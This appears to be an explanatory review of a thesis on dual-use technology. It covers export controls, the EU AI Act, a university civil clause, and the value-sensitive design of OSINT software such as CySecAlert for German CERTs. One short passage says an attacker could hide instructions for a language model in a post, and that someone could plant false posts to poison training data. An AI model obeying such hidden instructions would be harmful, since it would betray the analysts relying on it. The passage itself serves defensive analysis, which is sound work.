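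Security companies complained that the definition also covered tools they needed for defensive work, since both attackers and defenders look for weaknesses in software. The arrangement therefore exempts tools such as debuggers, which programmers use to find errors. In 2021 the EU shifted the emphasis from the product to its use. Authorities can now require a licence for an unlisted surveillance tool if they know of a risk to human rights, but they still have to find out who the real user will be.

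Riebe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not yet cover AI. Its lists then had no entry for AI as such, although they included some high-performance computers. New entries need the consent of every member, including Russia. In September 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing chips to the EU's own list without waiting for a Wassenaar decision.

The chapter's account of the EU's AI Act relies on the political deal of December 2023 and needs several corrections. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties such as model evaluations, adversarial testing and reports on energy use apply mainly to the most powerful general-purpose models, not to high-risk systems, as the chapter states. High-risk systems have their own requirements, including risk management and human oversight. The lowest maximum fine for companies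 is 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover, not 1.5%. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

The chapter also omits the act's most important exception for dual-use technology, which is that it does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The act covers image recognition software that a company sells to a police force, but not software that the company develops and sells only for an army. Riebe and her co-authors expect the EU's rules to influence products around the world. The act can influence weapons only indirectly, through civilian products that armed forces later adapt.

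### The civil clause at TU Darmstadt

Universities can set rules for research long before it produces anything to export. In Germany, 76 universities have adopted a civil clause, a commitment to research and teach for peaceful, civilian purposes only. TU Darmstadt made a first commitment in 1973, which concerned the sources of research money. Its senate adopted the present clause in 2012, and a procedure for applying it followed in 2014.

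Researchers answer eight questions about a project's aim, design, funding and publication of results. If a project raises concerns, the ethics committee gives the university's leadership a recommendation. Riebe and colleagues consider this procedure unusual because many universities only issued a declaration.

Suppose an engineering group wants to develop drone navigation that works without satellite signals. The group intends it for rescue services, but an arms manufacturer offers to fund the work. Because the group cannot exclude a military use, it has to consider whether that use would go beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence. It also has to disclose that the funder sells to the military and consider whether it would come to depend on the money. If the contract let the company delay publication, the group would have a further reason to involve the committee.

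The questionnaire is thus more permissive than the clause, which refers to exclusively peaceful goals and civilian purposes. Riebe and colleagues acknowledge that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research. They value the questions for making researchers discuss risks openly and for limiting the influence of defence funding and secrecy agreements.

Critics object that civil clauses restrict academic freedom and deprive researchers of funding. They also argue that the German armed forces are under democratic control and need equipment for defence and peacekeeping. These arguments have gained weight since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Critics now say that the clauses make it harder to equip the armed forces, and some want the clauses abolished. Advisers to the German government and the EU have questioned whether civilian and military research funding should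 be separate at all. In July 2024 Bavaria's parliament banned civil clauses at the state's universities. The ban does not affect Darmstadt, which is in Hesse.

Riebe and colleagues want universities to keep discussing how to interpret the clauses and to adapt them as circumstances change. They do not defend the clauses unconditionally or call for their abolition. They concede that civilian and military work are hard to separate because knowledge passes between them, although their studies of careers and patents found little sign of such transfer. A procedure like Darmstadt's can allow defensive research, so the criticism that it leaves the armed forces without equipment applies less to it than to an outright ban. But the committee only makes recommendations, and what the clause prevents depends on how honestly researchers answer and what the university's leadership decides.

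## Designing security software with misuse in mind

A program that searches public posts for news of cyberattacks can also be used to watch people. An analyst can get early warning of a software flaw by following security experts' posts and looking for topics that several of them suddenly discuss. Police could monitor protesters' accounts in the same way. In the design part of her thesis, Riebe examines this problem in open-source intelligence (OSINT) software for German computer emergency response teams (CERTs).

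Riebe uses value-sensitive design, a method associated with the American researcher Batya Friedman. It turns the values of everyone a system affects into requirements, where a value is anything a person or group considers important in life. In the conceptual step, designers work out who these people are and what may matter to them. In the empirical step, they ask those people and study the place where the system will run. In the technical step, they build or examine the system. Designers are supposed to repeat the steps, because each can correct the others.

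### From a conflict to a requirement

In *Values and Value Conflicts in the Context of OSINT Technologies for Cybersecurity Incident Response*, Riebe, Bäumler and colleagues (2024) first reviewed the technical literature. They searched four databases, got 1,419 results and kept 73 papers that present OSINT systems for cybersecurity. Some of these systems identify individuals, such as employees who might turn against their employer.

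Only 11 of the 73 papers considered ethical, legal or social effects. Two of the 11 argued that using only public data avoids ethical problems. This argument is weak because combining thousands of a person's posts can reveal things that no single post does. Four others came from one group of researchers, who worked on detecting disloyal employees and wanted strict conditions for such screening.

The team then held nine interviews and a focus group with seven developers and researchers. Five interviewees worked for CERTs and three for organisations that might later use the tools. Only one, a cybersecurity activist, represented the people whose posts the tools would collect. Participants talked about efficiency in 67 passages and about privacy in 25, but these counts are weak evidence of how important privacy is, because 15 of the 16 participants were likely to build or use such tools.

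Riebe and colleagues found eight conflicts, cases in which two values call for incompatible designs and neither clearly outweighs the other. One is between privacy and efficiency. CERT staff wanted software to collect and sort public information because doing it by hand takes too long. But the more the software collects, the more it intrudes on the privacy of the people who posted the information, and one employee pointed out that the law forbids some CERTs from evaluating public sources automatically.

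The team recommends using sources that specialise in cybersecurity, collecting as little data as possible and deleting it at fixed intervals. A CERT that needs warnings about email servers can follow security researchers' professional accounts instead of searching all of Twitter for the word "email". This also leaves less irrelevant material to sort, so the requirement serves both values. However, the CERT may miss a warning from an account it doesn't follow.

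The requirement also fits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of privacy, which Riebe adopts. Nissenbaum holds that using information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Experts post warnings for others in their field to read, so a CERT that reads them follows those norms, while an employer who searches the same posts for signs of disloyalty breaks them.

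### What CERTs need and what the public accepts

Riebe, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) studied the work of German CERTs through 15 interviews and 25 documents. Germany has 13 CERTs for its 16 states and one for the federal administration. Six of the 14 agreed to interviews, and the documents covered the other eight.

Staff checked manufacturers' websites and security warnings by hand, which could take two hours a day. The same flaw often appeared in several sources, so staff also had to remove duplicates. Some teams also followed experts on Twitter. One employee wanted more automation but said, "we are thwarted a bit by our lawyers", who first needed a legal basis. The study therefore recommends software that removes duplicates, protects privacy and consists of separate modules. A team that is not allowed to collect social media posts could leave that module out.

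The study also scored the teams' abilities. CERTs in ministries scored 79% for coordinating work with other organisations, compared with 43% for those at IT service providers. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers counted missing information as zero and had more interviews with ministry staff.

In September 2021, Riebe, Biselli and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,093 people for *Privacy Concerns and Acceptance Factors of OSINT for Cybersecurity*. The sample represented the German population by age, gender, education, income and state. The team estimated how acceptance of OSINT varied with four other attitudes and habits:

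acceptance = 1.38 + 0.63 × perceived need + 0.05 × perceived cyber threat − 0.06 × privacy concerns + 0.02 × protective behaviour

If two people differ only in that one rates the need for OSINT a point higher, the model puts that person's acceptance 0.63 points higher. Privacy concerns matter much less. Even between the least and the most worried people on the five-point scale, the difference in acceptance is only about 0.25 points. Protective behaviour, such as using encrypted messengers, had no statistically significant effect. (The text of the thesis gives 0.02 for perceived threat, but the test statistic fits the 0.05 in its table.)

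The four factors explain 63% of the variation in acceptance, but perceived need accounts for most of this. Perceived need is hard to separate from acceptance, because someone who thinks the authorities need a tool will usually approve of it. The survey also cannot show whether changing one attitude would change another.

Among survey respondents with few privacy concerns, those who knew more about OSINT accepted it more, but knowledge made almost no difference among respondents with many concerns. Riebe and colleagues recommend that authorities be open about their use of such systems. That is right on democratic grounds, but the survey gives little reason to expect that openness will persuade citizens who are worried about privacy.

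Public acceptance of a use is also a poor guide to its risk of misuse. Of the uses in the survey, participants most readily accepted police analysis of public data to pursue crime, even though this is closer to watching individuals than searching for software flaws is. About half were neutral about government agencies using OSINT, perhaps because they had never thought about it.

### How CySecAlert works

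Riebe, Wirth and colleagues (2021) built CySecAlert, which warns CERTs of new threats discussed on Twitter. The program picks out relevant posts, groups those about the same event and alerts an analyst when a group is large enough. They tested it on posts by 170 cybersecurity experts taken from published lists.

To recognise relevant posts, CySecAlert needs examples that a person has labelled. Most posts are irrelevant, so labelling them at random wastes effort. With uncertainty sampling, the person instead labels the posts that are hardest for the program to classify. CySecAlert compares an unlabelled post with the 50 most similar labelled ones. If 48 of these are relevant, the new post probably is too, and labelling it would add little. If only 26 are relevant, the classification is uncertain, so the person labels this post next. CySecAlert then uses the labelled posts to train a random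 forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each new post.

In the tests, 300 posts chosen this way produced a better classifier than 1,000 chosen at random. Labeling more than about 600 posts, roughly a tenth of each dataset, brought little further improvement.

To group the relevant posts, CySecAlert turns each into a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

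similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 0 if the posts share no words and 1 if their weights have the same proportions. Suppose one post reads "exchange server flaw exploited", another reads "patch exchange server flaw", and all words have equal weight. The posts share three of their four words, so the similarity is 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75. In the final test, a post joined the most similar group if the similarity was at least 0.25, and otherwise started a new group. The threshold for an alert was five posts.

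The team tested the whole system on two periods:

| | December 2019 | 1–14 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 6,525 | 6,780 |
| Relevant posts | 724 | 1,000 |
| Relevant events detected | 90.48% | 93.88% |
| False alert rate | 5% | 14.81% |

The detection rate is the share of relevant events for which the system raised an alert. The false alert rate is the share of alerts that were wrong. An alert counted as wrong if at least half of its posts were irrelevant, no single event dominated the group, or an earlier alert had already covered the event.

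The smallest whole numbers that fit the May percentages are 49 events, of which the system found 46, and 54 alerts, of which 8 were wrong. An analyst would have received about four alerts a day instead of reading 6,780 posts in two weeks. About one alert every two days would have been wrong, and the system would have missed three events. A wrong alert wastes a few minutes, but a missed event may leave a server open to attack, so a CERT would still have to check its other sources.

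The results would probably be worse on new posts, because the team chose the thresholds using the same two datasets and the 600 training posts seem to come from them too. The system also raises no alert while only one or two experts are discussing a flaw, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Riebe presents CySecAlert as the product of the earlier steps, but the dates do not fit that order. Its data end in July 2020, and notes on the software date from that August. The literature review began at the end of May 2021, and the survey followed in September. The program does meet the demand for specialist sources, but the team chose those sources before completing the studies meant to justify them. CySecAlert also drops posts from its groups after 14 days to keep the program fast, but this is not the same as deleting them from its database.

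### Twitter access and language models

In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free access that programs like CySecAlert relied on. The cheapest plan for reading posts then cost $100 a month and covered 10,000 posts, while the 170 experts had published about 18,400 a month, including retweets. Many security experts have also moved to other networks, such as Mastodon. Keeping the list of accounts short now saves money as well as protecting privacy, but a CERT that relies on one platform can suddenly lose its source.

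CySecAlert compares words, so it may treat two posts as separate events if one uses a flaw's nickname and the other its official number. Riebe and her co-authors expected neural networks to improve the results but chose simpler methods that an ordinary computer could retrain quickly. A current language model can sort posts from a written instruction, with few or no labelled examples. Uncertainty sampling therefore saves less work than it did in 2021, although a CERT still needs labelled posts to check the model.

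Such a model brings new risks. If it runs on an outside company's servers, the CERT gives that company the posts and reveals what it is looking for. An attacker can also hide instructions for the model in a post. The focus group had worried about a similar attack, in which someone who knows the sources plants false posts to corrupt the training data.

### From threats to hate speech

Riebe's thesis went through the technical step only once. Kaufhold, Riebe, Bayer and Reuter (2024) went further in *'We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media'*, which won a best paper award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. According to PEASEC, they developed a dashboard for CERTs in three rounds from 2021 to 2023. They held 25 interviews, four design workshops and 25 sessions in which someone worked through tasks on the dashboard to find problems.

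The dashboard draws on several platforms, which makes a CERT less dependent on Twitter, but every added source brings in posts from more people. The requirements that PEASEC lists mainly concern the analysts' work, such as combining sources, assessing information and sending warnings. The repeated rounds therefore probably helped the analysts more than the people whose posts the dashboard collects.

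In 2025, Bäumler, Riebe, Kaufhold and Reuter published a study of German reporting centres for online hate speech, based on 15 interviews with staff. These non-profit centres pass criminal posts to law enforcement, ask platforms to delete content and advise victims. PEASEC's summary lists borderline cases, psychological strain and repetitive manual work among the centres' problems. The study makes nine recommendations for designing and researching software that could help with tasks such as collecting posts and deciding which to assess first.

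Mistakes are more serious in detecting hate speech than in cybersecurity. A false alert from CySecAlert wastes an analyst's time, but software that wrongly classifies a lawful post as hate speech can lead a centre to report it to the police. Staff therefore need to be able to overrule the software.

### Repurposing a finished tool

Value-sensitive design can prevent some harm by the intended users. For example, a CERT that follows 170 experts on Twitter learns less about the public than one that searches the whole platform. However, people who later take over the software do not have to follow the method.

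CySecAlert would be easy to repurpose. Someone could replace the experts' accounts with journalists' accounts and label 600 posts as politically interesting or not. At ten seconds a post, the labeling would take an hour and 40 minutes. With a language model, a new instruction might be enough. The program also doesn't limit the number of accounts. Riebe and her co-authors estimated that an ordinary desktop computer could process 20,000 posts from 8,000 accounts in just under 15 minutes. They also announced that they would publish the source code.

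A CERT could let only its data protection officer change the list of accounts, and could log every change. That would make misuse by its own staff harder to hide, but anyone with a copy of the code could remove both safeguards. The main protection against misuse by others is the law on who may collect such data, and a regulator that enforces it.

Riebe writes that the focus group discussed unintended uses, but none of the eight conflicts concerns someone else taking over the tool. She proposes adding dual-use scenarios and threat models to the conceptual and empirical steps. For CySecAlert, one such scenario could be a ministry using the program to monitor government critics. The designers would then have had to weigh the activist's wish for open source code against the risk of giving that ministry a working tool.
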